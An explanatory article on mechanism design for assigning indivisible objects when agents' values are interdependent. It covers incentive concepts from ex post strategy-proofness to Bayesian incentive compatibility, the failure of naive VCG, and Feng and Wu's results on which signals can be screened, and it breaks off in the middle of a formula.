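# Assigning objects when valuations are interdependent: what dominant strategies, ex post equilibrium and weaker concepts can implement

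## What is an assignment problem with interdependent values?

An assignment problem arises when several people each need one item from a fixed stock of indivisible items, and somebody has to decide who gets which. Universities face this problem when they allocate dormitory rooms, as do employers with offices and parking spaces, school districts with school places, and governments with radio spectrum licences. In the standard version, there are n people, called agents, and n objects, and an assignment matches them one-to-one. The number of possible assignments grows quickly, from two with two agents and two objects to 3,628,800 with ten of each.

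The problem comes in two forms. If money can change hands, as when a government sells spectrum, each agent puts a monetary value on each object, and the designer of the rules looks for the assignment with the highest total value. The form without money is called the house allocation problem, and the designer has only the agents' rankings of the objects. Cho (2016), in *Indivisible Goods Allocation*, describes it as a list of agents, an equal number of houses and a strict preference ordering for each agent. A school district normally cannot sell places in its schools, so it faces a house allocation problem.

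In both forms, the right assignment depends on information that only the agents have, not the designer, and an agent who expects to do better by lying may lie. This subject belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for agents who have private information and may lie about it.

### What agents know, and what they care about

An agent's signal, also called her type, is the private information she holds before the assignment. Values are private when an agent's value for each object depends only on her own signal, and interdependent when it also depends on other agents' signals.

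Most matching theory assumes private values, but Che, Kim and Kojima (2012), in *Efficient Assignment with Interdependent Values*, argue that this assumption fits school choice badly. Parents often know too little about schools to have clear preferences, and they change their minds after reading guidebooks, touring schools and talking to other parents. Private and interdependent values can also predict opposite behaviour. Suppose a district's rule means that a family that misses its first choice may lose its second as well, and a parent hears that a certain school is popular. If she already knows what she thinks of the school, the news is a reason not to rank it first, because competition will be stiff. But if she is still deciding, the news may be a reason to rank it first, because it suggests that other parents think the school is good.

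Auctions supply the other stock example. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, describe wildcatters bidding for the right to drill on a tract of land. If one of them has run a geological test, her result bears on what the tract is worth to all of them. (Dasgupta and Maskin call this "common values", a phrase that other economists keep for the special case in which all bidders share a single valuation.)

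Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite (2023), in *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities*, trace the interdependence to an unknown state of the world. In their example, firms want blocks of spectrum, whose value depends on whether legislators will pass a net neutrality bill requiring internet providers to treat all content alike. Each firm knows how its own profits would vary with the outcome and has a private signal about that outcome, perhaps from lobbying. If firm 1 could see firm 2's signal, it would revise its estimate of the bill's chances, and therefore of every block's value. The expected value of a block to firm 1, given everyone's information, is thus a function of all the signals.

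Interdependence, in which an agent's value for an object depends on what other agents know, is easy to confuse with an allocative externality, in which it depends on what other agents get. A firm suffers an allocative externality if its neighbour on the spectrum causes interference, even when nobody has private information. The counterpart in schools is a peer effect, where a parent cares which children will be her child's classmates. Che and colleagues explicitly set such cases aside. Interdependence and allocative externalities can occur separately or together, and Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, sort auction models by which of them are present. Their example, the European sale of third-generation mobile licences, has both. The value of a licence depended on how many rivals held one in the same country and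 who they were, which is an allocative externality. Rivals also had private information about technology, costs and future demand that affected everyone's profits, which is interdependence.

Allocative externalities also change how the total value of an assignment is calculated. Without them, it is a sum with one term for each agent and the object she receives. Daddario and colleagues subtract an interference cost for each pair of matches that occur together, which makes finding the best assignment a quadratic assignment problem. The example that follows has interdependent values but no allocative externalities.

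### Two agents and two objects

Let agents 1 and 2 be parents, and let a and b be schools with one place left in each. School a is new, and each parent has gathered some evidence about it. Their signals, s1 and s2, are numbers between 0 and 1, and a higher number is better news about a. Since each parent will get one school or the other, all that matters for her ranking is how much more she values a than b. Call this gain u1 for agent 1 and u2 for agent 2, and let

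u1 = s1 + 0.5·s2 − 0.75

u2 = s2 + 0.5·s1 − 0.75

A parent prefers a when her gain is positive and b when it is negative. Each parent gives her own evidence full weight and the other's evidence half weight, perhaps because part of what she has learned concerns only her own child. Che and colleagues use the same kind of set-up, with general functions instead of the numbers.

If agent 1's signal is 0.6, her gain from a over b is 0.5·s2 − 0.15, so she prefers a if s2 is above 0.3 and b if it is below. She does not know s2, so she does not know which school she prefers. Only a parent with a signal above 0.75 or below 0.25 can be sure of her ranking.

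The pairs (s1, s2) form a square, with s1 on the horizontal axis and s2 on the vertical axis. Agent 1 is indifferent between the schools on the line from (0.75, 0) to (0.25, 1) and prefers a to the right of it. Agent 2 is indifferent on the line from (0, 0.75) to (1, 0.25) and prefers a above it. The lines cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the square into four regions. Each region is named by the agents' preferred schools, with agent 1's first.

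| Region | Agent 1 prefers | Agent 2 prefers | Place in the square | Share of the area | A point inside, with gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saa | a | a | upper right | 3/8 | (0.9, 0.8): u1 = 0.55, u2 = 0.50 |
| Sab | a | b | lower right | 1/8 | (0.9, 0.1): u1 = 0.20, u2 = −0.20 |
| Sba | b | a | upper left | 1/8 | (0.1, 0.9): u1 = −0.20, u2 = 0.20 |
| Sbb | b | b | lower left | 3/8 | (0.2, 0.1): u1 = −0.50, u2 = −0.55 |

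The parents want the same school in Saa and Sbb, but in Sab and Sba they want different schools and can both have their first choice. If the signals are independent and every value is equally likely, the parents want different schools only a quarter of the time. In a private-value version, where each parent's gain is their own signal minus 0.5, the indifference lines are vertical and horizontal, the four regions are equal quarters, and the parents want different schools half the time. Interdependence tilts the lines and makes the parents' rankings more alike, so in this example they compete for the same place more often.

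The example satisfies single crossing, an important condition in the theory, which requires that an agent's signal change her own value more than it changes anyone else's. When s1 rises by 0.1, u1 rises by 0.1 and u2 by only 0.05. The effects of s2 are symmetric. Dasgupta and Maskin, who study the sale of a single good, need the condition only at points where two bidders tie for the highest value. Under private values it holds trivially, because an agent's signal does not affect anyone else's value.

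### Two standards of efficiency

An assignment is Pareto efficient if no other assignment makes someone better off and no one worse off. In Sab, the only Pareto efficient assignment gives a to agent 1 and b to agent 2, and in Sba it is the reverse. In Saa and Sbb, which together cover three quarters of the square, both assignments are Pareto efficient because swapping the schools always hurts one of the agents.

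An assignment is utilitarian efficient if it maximises the sum of values. Giving a to agent 1 and b to agent 2 yields a higher sum than the reverse exactly when u1 exceeds u2. In the example, u1 − u2 = 0.5·(s1 − s2), so the utilitarian rule assigns school a to the agent with the higher signal, which is agent 1 when the signals are (0.9, 0.8).

The sum of values is the natural standard when agents can pay each other. Suppose agent 2 holds the place in school a at (0.9, 0.8). Agent 1 could offer her 0.52 to swap. Agent 1 would gain 0.03 and agent 2 would gain 0.02, so the original assignment is wasteful when payments are possible. As Che and colleagues point out, Pareto efficiency is then equivalent to utilitarian efficiency. Without payments, Pareto efficiency is a far weaker condition, which many assignments usually satisfy. Economists sometimes weaken it further. *Minimally rational reallocation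 of objects* (2026) includes a condition called pair efficiency, under which no two agents could both gain by exchanging what they hold. This is the same as Pareto efficiency when there are only two agents, but with more agents, a longer chain of trades could still benefit everyone in it.

Both standards here are evaluated at all the agents' true signals, so an assignment can be inefficient even when no agent has reason to complain based on her own signal alone.

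### Mechanisms and truthful reports

A mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports into an assignment and, if payments are allowed, into payments as well. The reports may be bids, ranked lists or anything else, and the rule may include a lottery. In a direct mechanism, each agent reports a signal.

By the revelation principle, we can consider only direct mechanisms without losing generality. Suppose agents play an equilibrium of any mechanism, each following a strategy that specifies what to do for each signal she might have. The designer can instead ask the agents for their signals and carry out their strategies for them. An agent who would gain by lying to the designer would also have gained by departing from her strategy in the original mechanism, which is impossible in equilibrium. So truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, with the same outcome. If no direct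 mechanism can achieve a goal with truthful reports in a given kind of equilibrium, no mechanism can achieve it in that kind of equilibrium.

The designer needs signals rather than rankings, because a parent with a signal of 0.6 has no settled ranking to write on a form. To use the reported signals, the designer must know how everyone's values depend on everyone's signals. Dasgupta and Maskin call that a strong assumption and prefer auction rules that don't require it.

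### Four incentive requirements

To define how good truth-telling must be, we need notation for an agent's payoff. Let s be her true signal and s′ another signal she might report. Let t be the other agents' true signals and r the signals they report. Write U(s′, r; s, t) for her payoff when she reports s′, the others report r, and the true signals are s and t. The reports, before the semicolon, determine which object she receives and what she pays, while the true signals, after it, determine what the object is worth to her.

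The most demanding requirement is the one that Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, study. A mechanism is ex post strategy-proof (ESP) if, for every agent and for all s, s′, t and r,

U(s, r; s, t) ≥ U(s′, r; s, t).

Truth is best whatever the others know and whatever they report. Ex post incentive compatibility (EPIC) keeps the first half of that guarantee and drops the second, because it sets r equal to t: for all s, s′ and t,

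U(s, t; s, t) ≥ U(s′, t; s, t).

The agent would not regret the truth after seeing everyone's signals, provided the others were truthful too.

The remaining requirements replace "for every t" with an average. Let E stand for the average over t, given what the agent knows from her own signal. A mechanism is interim strategy-proof (ISP) if, for all s and s′ and for every reporting strategy σ that turns the others' true signals into reports,

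E[U(s, σ(t); s, t)] ≥ E[U(s′, σ(t); s, t)].

The strategy σ is there for a reason. It allows the others' reports to move with their signals in any pattern, so that winning an object may itself be bad news about what the object is worth. Finally, a mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) if truth is best on average when the others are truthful: for all s and s′,

E[U(s, t; s, t)] ≥ E[U(s′, t; s, t)].

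| | Whatever the others report | Provided the others report truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is best for every realisation of the others' signals | ESP | EPIC |
| Truth is best on average over the others' signals | ISP | BIC |

Moving right or down in the table weakens the requirement. ESP implies both ISP and EPIC, and each of these implies BIC, but neither ISP nor EPIC implies the other. For example, suppose the parents' signals are independent and uniform, and the district ignores agent 2's report and gives agent 1 school a if she reports a signal above 0.5 and school b otherwise. Averaged over s2, agent 1's gain from a is s1 − 0.5, so reporting truthfully is best for her on average whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 cannot gain by misreporting because the report has no effect. The mechanism is therefore ISP. It is not EPIC because when the signals are (0.6, 0.1), agent 1 receives a although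 u1 is −0.10, and she would have done better to report 0.4. Once there are payments, a mechanism can also be EPIC but not ISP.

Which requirement is right depends on what the designer can take for granted, and Feng and Wu distinguish four cases. If agents know the distribution of signals and can predict one another's behaviour, BIC is enough. If they know the distribution but cannot be relied on to predict behaviour, perhaps because they have never played before, ISP is appropriate. If they can predict behaviour but nobody can be sure of the distribution, EPIC is appropriate. If both kinds of knowledge are missing, only ESP is enough. The distribution matters because a guarantee that holds on average is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate that average. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, start from the economist Robert Wilson's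 1987 complaint that game theorists too readily treat as common knowledge such things as "one agent's probability assessment about another's preferences or information".

When a mechanism without money uses lotteries, an agent's ranking of the objects does not show how she compares one lottery with another. Che and colleagues' version of EPIC therefore requires that telling the truth give her at least as high a chance of her favourite object as any lie would, at least as high a chance of one of her top two, and so on down the list. With two objects, truth-telling must give her the highest available chance of the one she prefers.

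Under private values, most of these distinctions disappear. The others' true signals t no longer affect what an object is worth to the agent, so her payoff becomes U(s′, r; s). ESP then requires U(s, r; s) ≥ U(s′, r; s) for every possible r, and EPIC requires U(s, t; s) ≥ U(s′, t; s) for every possible t. These conditions are the same because r and t range over the same set of signals. ISP is also equivalent, because the others might send the same report r whatever their signals, and against that strategy the ISP inequality is the ESP inequality. All three become ordinary strategy-proofness, which means that telling the truth is a dominant strategy, best whatever anyone else does, while BIC remains weaker. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, state the equivalence in general terms. This equivalence explains why researchers who assumed private values seldom had to say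 which of the three they meant.

### What private values allow

With private values and money, the designer can achieve full utilitarian efficiency in dominant strategies. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the assignment with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss her presence causes the others, that is, the most they could have had in total without her, minus what they have in the chosen assignment. Her payoff is her own value minus this charge, which equals the total value of the chosen assignment (her own true value plus the others' reported values) minus a number that her report cannot affect. Because the mechanism maximises total reported value, reporting truthfully makes it maximise her payoff, whatever the others have reported.

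In the private-value version of the example, with gains of s1 − 0.5 and s2 − 0.5, signals of 0.9 and 0.8 give gains of 0.4 and 0.3. Agent 1 gets school a and pays 0.3, which is what agent 2 would have gained from a if agent 1 were absent. Agent 2 pays nothing. She could win a by reporting a signal above 0.9, but she would then pay 0.4 for a gain of 0.3. Jehiel and Moldovanu note that truthful reporting remains dominant in VCG even with allocative externalities, where agents care about the whole assignment, as long as each agent's information affects only her own payoff. Daddario and colleagues show for their spectrum problem that, in the private-value case, no firm does worse by participating than by staying out, and the authority never has to pay a firm.

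Without money, the designer can achieve Pareto efficiency in dominant strategies. The simplest way is serial dictatorship, in which agents choose one after another in a fixed order. Cho gives a short proof that it is strategy-proof. An agent's report doesn't affect which objects are left when her turn comes, and by reporting truthfully she gets the best of them. Serial dictatorship is also Pareto efficient. Suppose some other assignment hurt nobody and helped somebody, and take the earliest chooser whom it helps. Everyone before her keeps the same object, so the object she prefers was available on her turn and she would have chosen it. The obvious objection is that the order is unfair, and the usual response is to draw it by lot.

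When each agent already owns an object, top trading cycles can reallocate the objects. Every agent points to the owner of the object she likes best. At least one loop must form, possibly an agent pointing to herself. Each agent in a loop takes the object she pointed to and leaves, and the rest repeat the process with the remaining objects until nobody is left. Roth proved in 1982 that this procedure is strategy-proof. Ma proved in 1994 that, with strict preferences, it is the only rule that is strategy-proof, Pareto efficient and individually rational (nobody ends up with an object worse than her own). *A characterization of strategy-proof probabilistic assignment rules* (2025) shows that top trading cycles remains the only candidate when rules may use lotteries and must satisfy individual rationality, a suitable form of strategy-proofness, and efficiency only between pairs of agents.

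These arguments all assume that an agent knows what the objects are worth to her, or at least how she ranks them, but Agent 1, with her signal of 0.6, knows neither. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, observe that the known extensions of Vickrey's auction to interdependent values generally lack dominant strategies. Che and colleagues prove that, without money, Pareto efficiency is incompatible even with ex post incentive compatibility (EPIC) under fairly mild conditions.

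## Why does truth-telling stop being a dominant strategy?

With private values, truth-telling is dominant in the VCG mechanism because an agent's report cannot change the price of the object she receives, and because she knows what the object is worth to her. Interdependent values undermine both conditions. A designer can choose payments that restore the first condition, but no payment formula can make up for an agent not knowing what an object is worth to her when that depends on information other agents may misreport.

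### An agent's report changes her own price

The naive way to run VCG with interdependent values is to collect everyone's signals, compute their values from them, and treat those values as private. In the running example, the district computes u1 and u2 from the two reports and runs VCG on them.

Suppose the signals are (0.9, 0.5). School a is worth 0.40 more than b to agent 1 and 0.20 more to agent 2. If both are truthful, agent 1 gets a and pays 0.20, because agent 2 would have gotten a without her. But the district computed that 0.20 partly from agent 1's own report, which counts for half in u2. The table shows the results of other reports by agent 1 when agent 2 is truthful. The last column is her true gain over getting b for free, minus her payment.

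| Agent 1 reports | Computed u2 | Agent 1 gets | She pays | Her net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (the truth) | 0.20 | a | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | a | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | 0.005 | a | 0.005 | 0.395 |
| 0.49 | −0.005 | b | 0.005 | −0.005 |

If she reports 0.51, she still gets school a and pays almost nothing. Its value to her doesn't change, because that depends on the true signals. Her lie only makes a seem less valuable to agent 2, so agent 2 seems to lose less by not getting it.

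When both agents prefer b, the profitable lie is to over-report, not under-report. At (0.2, 0.1), agent 2 gets b and pays 0.50, the amount agent 1 loses by taking a rather than b. If agent 2 reports 0.19 instead of 0.1, she still gets b but pays only 0.455, because her higher report makes agent 1 appear to value a more.

The best lie in the table is a report just above agent 2's signal, which agent 1 does not know. If she reports too low, she loses the school. That risk limits how far she will lower her report, but she still gains by lying. If she regards every value of s2 as equally likely and expects agent 2 to be truthful, then with a signal of 0.9 her best report is about 0.73. It gives her an average net gain of 0.18, against 0.16 for the truth. So naive VCG fails even Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), the weakest of the four requirements. McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *Implementation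 with interdependent valuations*, note that this failure is general. They also point out that agents have a reason to spy on one another when their best reports depend on what others know. Here agent 1 would pay to learn agent 2's signal, whereas in private-value VCG she would gain nothing from it.

The same flaw appears in the spectrum problem, because a firm's report about the net neutrality bill changes the computed value of every block to every firm. A firm with good news can lower what it pays by reporting worse news, so Daddario and colleagues rule out a naive use of VCG. They have the authority elicit the firms' signals in a separate step before it asks for their valuations.

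How much an agent can gain this way depends on how far her report moves the estimate of the unknown state. McLean and Postlewaite prove that, if the others are truthful, the gain from a lie is at most

2M(n − 1) × D,

where M is an upper limit on any agent's value, n is the number of agents, and D is the total change that the lie makes in the probabilities of the possible states. Take two firms whose values never exceed $100 million. If a lie moves the chance of the bill passing from 50% to 51%, the chance of its failing moves by a point as well, so D is 0.02 and the lie can gain at most $4 million. Under private values there is no unknown state to estimate, so D is zero and lying gains nothing, which is Vickrey's original result.

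In the school example, agent 1 can still gain by misreporting if the district sets her price by estimating what agent 2 would have had without her from agent 2's signal alone. McLean and Postlewaite describe this version of VCG too. Let b be worth a fixed amount to everyone, and let the signals be (0.7, 0.8), so that agent 2 gets a. With agent 1's report, agent 2's computed gain is 0.40. Without it, the district would set s1 to its average of 0.5 and estimate the gain at 0.30. The formula pays agent 1 the difference, 0.10, as if her report had created that value. By reporting 0.79, she raises the payment she receives to 0.145 without changing who gets which school.

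### No single price is right in every state

A better correction charges the winner what object a would be worth if her signal equaled the other parent's. The price then doesn't depend on her own report, and reporting truthfully is best for her as long as the other parent does too, but it is still not a dominant strategy.

Suppose agent 1's signal is 0.65 and agent 2 reports 0.6. The corrected price of school a is 0.15, and a truthful agent 1 gets a. If agent 2's signal really is 0.6, a is worth 0.20 more to agent 1 than b, so she gains by paying the price. But if agent 2's signal is really 0.1, a is worth 0.05 less to her than b, and paying 0.15 for it leaves her 0.20 worse off than if she had reported a signal below 0.6. A misreport can also make a truthful agent 1 miss a school she would gain from buying. If agent 2 reports 0.7 when her signal is 0.9, the price of a is 0.30 and agent 1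 gets b, although a is worth 0.35 more to her. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) gives up on dominance in auctions for the same reason, that the auctioneer may overcharge one bidder when another misreports.

Under private values, agent 1 knows her gain from getting object a, so a lie by agent 2 can change only the price she compares with that gain. With interdependent values, the object's worth to agent 1 also depends on agent 2's signal, and she sees neither that signal nor a reliable report of it.

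This problem arises however the district calculates the price. For any fixed report by agent 2, two reports that both get agent 1 school a must cost her the same, or she would always send the cheaper one. The same is true of b, so she effectively faces a fixed price for having a instead of b. With a signal of 0.65, her true gain from a is 0.5·s2 − 0.10, which runs from −0.10 when s2 is 0 to 0.40 when s2 is 1. At any price strictly between those two figures, she should take a for some values of s2 and b for others. Agent 2's report is the same in all these cases, so the district cannot tell them apart, and whichever school a truthful report gets her is the wrong one in some of them.

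She is sure not to regret her choice only if the price is outside that range, and a price that guarantees this for one signal may not do so for another. With a signal of 0.60, her gain runs from −0.15 to 0.35. Suppose the district wants to give her *a* when her signal is 0.65 and *b* when it is 0.60. No price can ensure that she never regrets either assignment, because the price must be at most −0.10 for *a* at 0.65 and at least 0.35 for *b* at 0.60.

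Using lotteries does not make truth-telling a dominant strategy. Feng and Wu's argument for a single good also applies here. If reporting 0.65 instead of 0.60 raised her chance of getting a by x, the extra payment would have to be at most −0.10x and at least 0.35x, which is impossible unless x is zero. So under any formula that uses only the reports, the district must give her the same chance of a at both signals. How much a mechanism can still achieve under this restriction depends on how closely spaced the possible signals are.

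Asking more elaborate questions would not help either. Agent 1 could tell the district, "Give me a only if agent 2's signal is above 0.5", but the district would have to rely on agent 2's report of that signal.

The mismatch between price and worth is the deeper of the two problems, because it remains even when agents cannot influence their own prices. McLean and Postlewaite study a case in which each agent's signal adds nothing to the estimate of the state once all the other signals are known, perhaps because several firms have read the same committee papers. D is then zero, so naive VCG is ex post incentive compatible (EPIC) without any correction. But truth-telling is still not dominant in general, since the others can distort the estimate by misreporting. An earlier draft by McLean and Postlewaite (2006), also called *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations*, makes a similar observation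 about an auction that Crémer and McLean designed in 1985. The auction's payments differ from VCG's, and under certain conditions they make truth-telling best against truthful rivals, but not always against rivals who misreport.

Feng and Wu find useful mechanisms with dominant strategies when values are interdependent and signals take only a few, widely spaced values. Some computer scientists who work on auctions overlook this possibility. *Private Interdependent Valuations* (2024), for example, calls EPIC the strongest possible requirement when values are interdependent. That claim does not hold in general, but it is a good working rule when signals vary continuously.

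### When winning is bad news

So far, agent 1 has made mistakes in particular states. Interim strategy-proofness (ISP) requires only that truth-telling be best on average, whatever the others do, so it could still hold if those mistakes cancelled out. A simple auction shows how it can fail.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Under private values, bidding one's true value is dominant. Feng and Wu (2023), in *Interim Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, change only the values. Two buyers compete for one good. Their signals, θ1 and θ2, are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The good is worth

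θi + β(θj − 1/2)

to buyer i, where θj is the other buyer's signal and β is a positive number that measures the interdependence. Since θj is 1/2 on average, buyer i's expected value is simply θi, and bidding θi looks like the natural way to be truthful.

Suppose that buyer 1's signal is 1/2, and that buyer 2 bids 1 when her own signal is at least 1/2 and just under 1/2 otherwise. If buyer 1 bids her expected value of 1/2, she wins only when buyer 2's signal is below 1/2. Buyer 2's signal then averages 1/4, so the good is worth 1/2 − β/4 on average, and buyer 1 pays almost 1/2 for it. She therefore loses about β/4 per win on average. If β is 0.4, she loses about 0.10 per win and, because she wins half the time, about 0.05 per auction. She would do better to bid nothing.

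Buyer 1 is right about the average value of the good, but she shouldn't rely on that average because she gets the good only in the bad half of the cases. Her mistake is a form of the winner's curse, which economists know best from auctions of mineral rights. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (2026) traces the interdependent-values model to these auctions. When several firms estimate how much oil lies under a tract, some estimates are too high and others too low. The firm with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so winning is evidence that a firm's rivals had lower estimates and that its own was too high. If it bid its full estimate, it has probably overpaid.

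What winning reveals depends on how the rivals bid, so the usual advice, to bid as if one had already learned it, leads to different bids against different rivals. If buyer 2's bids had nothing to do with her signal, winning would reveal nothing, and buyer 1 should bid 1/2. Suppose instead that buyer 2 bids slightly more than 1/2 when her signal is at least 1/2, and zero otherwise. If buyer 1 raised her bid from 1/2 to just above buyer 2's higher bid, she would add only wins in which the good is worth 1/2 + β/4 to her on average, at a price barely above 1/2. She should therefore bid more than 1/2 against this rival, but less than 1/2 against Feng and Wu's rival (if β is at most 1). No bid is best against both, so with a signal of 1/2 she has no dominant strategy in this auction, even when she judges her bids only by their average results.

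A bidder who can rule out some of her rival's bids can learn more about what the good is worth. Chung and Ely consider a second-price auction with two bidders, each of whom values the good more when either signal is higher. The rival has no reason to bid more than the good could possibly be worth to her given her signal. If a bidder rules out such bids, she can infer from the price at which she wins that her rival's signal was at least a certain size, and therefore that the good is worth at least a certain amount. This inference requires assuming that her rival does not bid foolishly, but a dominant strategy must be optimal whatever the rival bids.

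## How much can dominant strategies implement?

When values are interdependent, efficient mechanisms with dominant strategies do not exist in general. Steven Williams and Roy Radner established this in *Informational Externalities and the Scope of Efficient Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (1988), and Jehiel and Moldovanu summarise the result in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (1998). According to Feng and Wu, the result applies when signals can take any value in an interval, holds however weak the interdependence is, and rules out even interim strategy-proofness (ISP). It therefore also rules out the stronger requirement, ex post strategy-proofness (ESP).

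Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean had discussed the subject three years earlier, in an article about a monopolist selling to buyers with interdependent demands. Jehiel and Moldovanu point out that Crémer and McLean's results do not cover a continuum of signals. This matters because dominant strategies can achieve much more when signals take only a few values. Feng and Wu work out exactly how much more in their 2026 paper.

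### Which signals can a seller tell apart?

Suppose a seller has one good and two buyers. Each buyer's signal is one of K + 1 evenly spaced numbers: 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1. The good is worth

θi + βθj

to buyer i, where θi is her own signal and θj is the other buyer's. When β is 0, values are private. When β is 1, the good is worth the same to both buyers.

Take two neighbouring signals that buyer 1 might have, a higher one H and a lower one L, so that H − L = 1/K. Hold buyer 2's report fixed. Let q(H) and q(L) be buyer 1's chances of winning when she reports H and L, and let p(H) and p(L) be her payments. Buyer 2's true signal is t, which may differ from her report. If buyer 1's signal is H, she must not gain by reporting L:

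q(H)(H + βt) − p(H) ≥ q(L)(H + βt) − p(L).

If her signal is L, she must not gain by reporting H:

q(L)(L + βt) − p(L) ≥ q(H)(L + βt) − p(H).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves (q(H) − q(L))(H − L) ≥ 0. A higher signal therefore cannot lower the chance of winning, just as under private values. Feng and Wu call this condition monotonicity.

Interdependence adds a further restriction, which appears when we rearrange the same two inequalities:

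(q(H) − q(L))(H + βt) ≥ p(H) − p(L) ≥ (q(H) − q(L))(L + βt).

The middle term is the price of the extra chance of winning. A buyer with signal H must be willing to pay it, and a buyer with signal L must not be. Under ESP, both must hold for every t, because the seller has no reliable way to learn t. The buyer with signal H is least willing to pay when t is 0, and the buyer with signal L is most tempted when t is 1. If q(H) is greater than q(L), we can divide by the difference and get

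H ≥ L + β.

Since H − L = 1/K, this means βK ≤ 1. If βK > 1, the seller must give buyer 1 the same chance of winning at both signals. The same holds for every other pair of neighbouring signals, so her report cannot affect her chance of winning.

If βK is at most 1, the seller can use any rule under which a buyer's chance of winning never falls as her report rises. For each step up the scale, the buyer pays her new signal times the resulting increase in her chance of winning.

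For each signal, Feng and Wu define the *valuation interval*, which runs from the lowest to the highest value the good could have for a buyer with that signal. Here it runs from θi to θi + β. Two signals *overlap* if their intervals share more than one point, and the seller cannot treat overlapping signals differently. If 0.2 overlaps with 0.3, and 0.3 with 0.4, the seller must also treat 0.2 and 0.4 alike, even if their own intervals do not overlap. Signals linked by such a chain are *entangled*.

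For single-good auctions in which every buyer's value always depends to some extent on the others' signals, Feng and Wu prove that a rule is ESP-implementable exactly when it meets two conditions for every buyer, whatever the others report:

- *Monotonicity*: if one signal's interval lies entirely above another's and the two signals are not entangled, the higher signal brings at least as high a chance of winning.
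- *Screenability*: entangled signals bring the same chance of winning.

The result covers any number of buyers, and a signal may be a list of several numbers, because only the interval it produces matters. The interdependence a seller can tolerate falls quickly as signals become finer. In the two-buyer auction, β can be as high as 1 with 2 possible signals, but only 0.1 with 11 and 0.01 with 101.

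### Three signals work and four do not

In the school example, each parent gives the other's evidence half weight, so β is 0.5. Suppose each parent's signal can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The relevant interval is now the range of a parent's gain from getting school a instead of school b.

| Parent's own signal | Gain from a if the other's signal is 0 | Gain from a if the other's signal is 1 |
|---|---|---|
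| 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The intervals touch at their ends but do not overlap, so the district can tell all three signals apart. It can achieve full utilitarian efficiency by giving a to the parent with the higher signal and, say, to agent 1 when the signals are equal.

The table also determines the prices. Suppose agent 2 reports 1. Agent 1 should then get a only if her own signal is 1, and the district charges 0.25 more for a than for b. With a signal of 1, she values a at least 0.25 more than b, whatever agent 2's true signal is. With a signal of 0.5, she never values a more than 0.25 above b. If agent 2 reports 0.5, agent 1 should get a with a signal of 0.5 or 1, and the district charges 0.25 more for b than for a. With a signal of 0, agent 1 is always willing to pay the extra 0.25 to avoid a, and with a higher signal she never strictly prefers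 to. In both cases, agent 1 has no reason to lie, even if agent 2 does.

The example shows that ex post incentive compatibility (EPIC) is not the strongest possible requirement here, contrary to a claim that *Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations* (2023) calls well known.

With four evenly spaced signals (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), it gets nothing. The intervals are roughly −0.75 to −0.25, −0.42 to 0.08, −0.08 to 0.42, and 0.25 to 0.75. Each overlaps with the next, so all four signals are entangled. The same is true of any finer evenly spaced grid.

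The district must treat a parent with a signal of 0 like a parent with a signal of 1, even though the first is sure to prefer b and the second is sure to prefer a. To serve the parents who are sure, the district would have to offer a choice between a higher and a lower chance of getting a, at some price. Whatever the price, the right choice for a parent with some signal in between would depend on what the other parent knows, so she would have no dominant strategy. ESP requires a dominant strategy for every possible signal, so the district can satisfy it only by offering no one this choice.

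In a two-parent example, this leaves only a fixed assignment or a fixed lottery. One parent gets object a exactly when the other does not, so if neither parent's report can change her own chance of getting it, neither report can change the outcome. With more agents, a report can still affect what others get. For example, a district could ask a third parent, who is not competing for the place, which of the other two should have it. Feng and Wu mention work by Axel Niemeyer and Justus Preusser (2024) showing that rules of this general kind can come close to the optimum in some settings without money, provided each agent has little influence on the overall estimate.

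### Efficient auctions and the general test

An auction is efficient if the good always goes to the buyer who values it most. For an efficient EPIC auction, designers need ordinary single crossing, meaning that a buyer who has the highest value still has it when her own signal rises. Feng and Wu prove that for an efficient ESP auction, designers need exactly *strong single crossing*. Under this condition, a buyer who has the highest value at some signal also has it at every signal that is higher than that one or entangled with it, holding the others' signals fixed.

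In the two-buyer auction, ordinary single crossing holds whenever β is at most 1, however many signals there are. Strong single crossing holds if β is at most 1/K and fails if β is larger. It fails because all of a buyer's signals are then entangled, so the condition would require that her own signal never affect whether she values the good most, when in fact it can.

The seller can charge the winner the highest value she could have placed on the good, in any state, with a losing signal. Suppose there are three possible signals, β is 0.2, and buyer 2 reports 0.5 and wins ties. Buyer 1 then wins only with a signal of 1. If the seller could trust buyer 2's report, he could charge any price from 0.6, buyer 1's value with a signal of 0.5, to 1.1, her value with a signal of 1. Because he cannot, he must allow for every signal buyer 2 might have. Buyer 1's value could be as high as 0.7 with a losing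 signal and as low as 1 with the winning one, so the price must lie between 0.7 and 1. This range shrinks to a single price as β rises to 0.5, and no price works for higher β.

A single good is a simple case, because all that an agent's report can do is move her chance of winning up or down. With three schools, a parent's report might move her from a to b, from b to c or from c to a, and her signals may not fall into any natural order from low to high. For such cases, Feng and Wu give a test called *generalised cyclical monotonicity*. Fix the other agents' reports, and let x(z) be what the agent gets when she reports z. Take any loop of her signals, z1, z2 and so on up to zm, with z(m+1) equal to z1. Then the sum over the loop of

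max over t of [value of x(z(k+1)) − value of x(z(k)), given her signal z(k) and the others' signals t]

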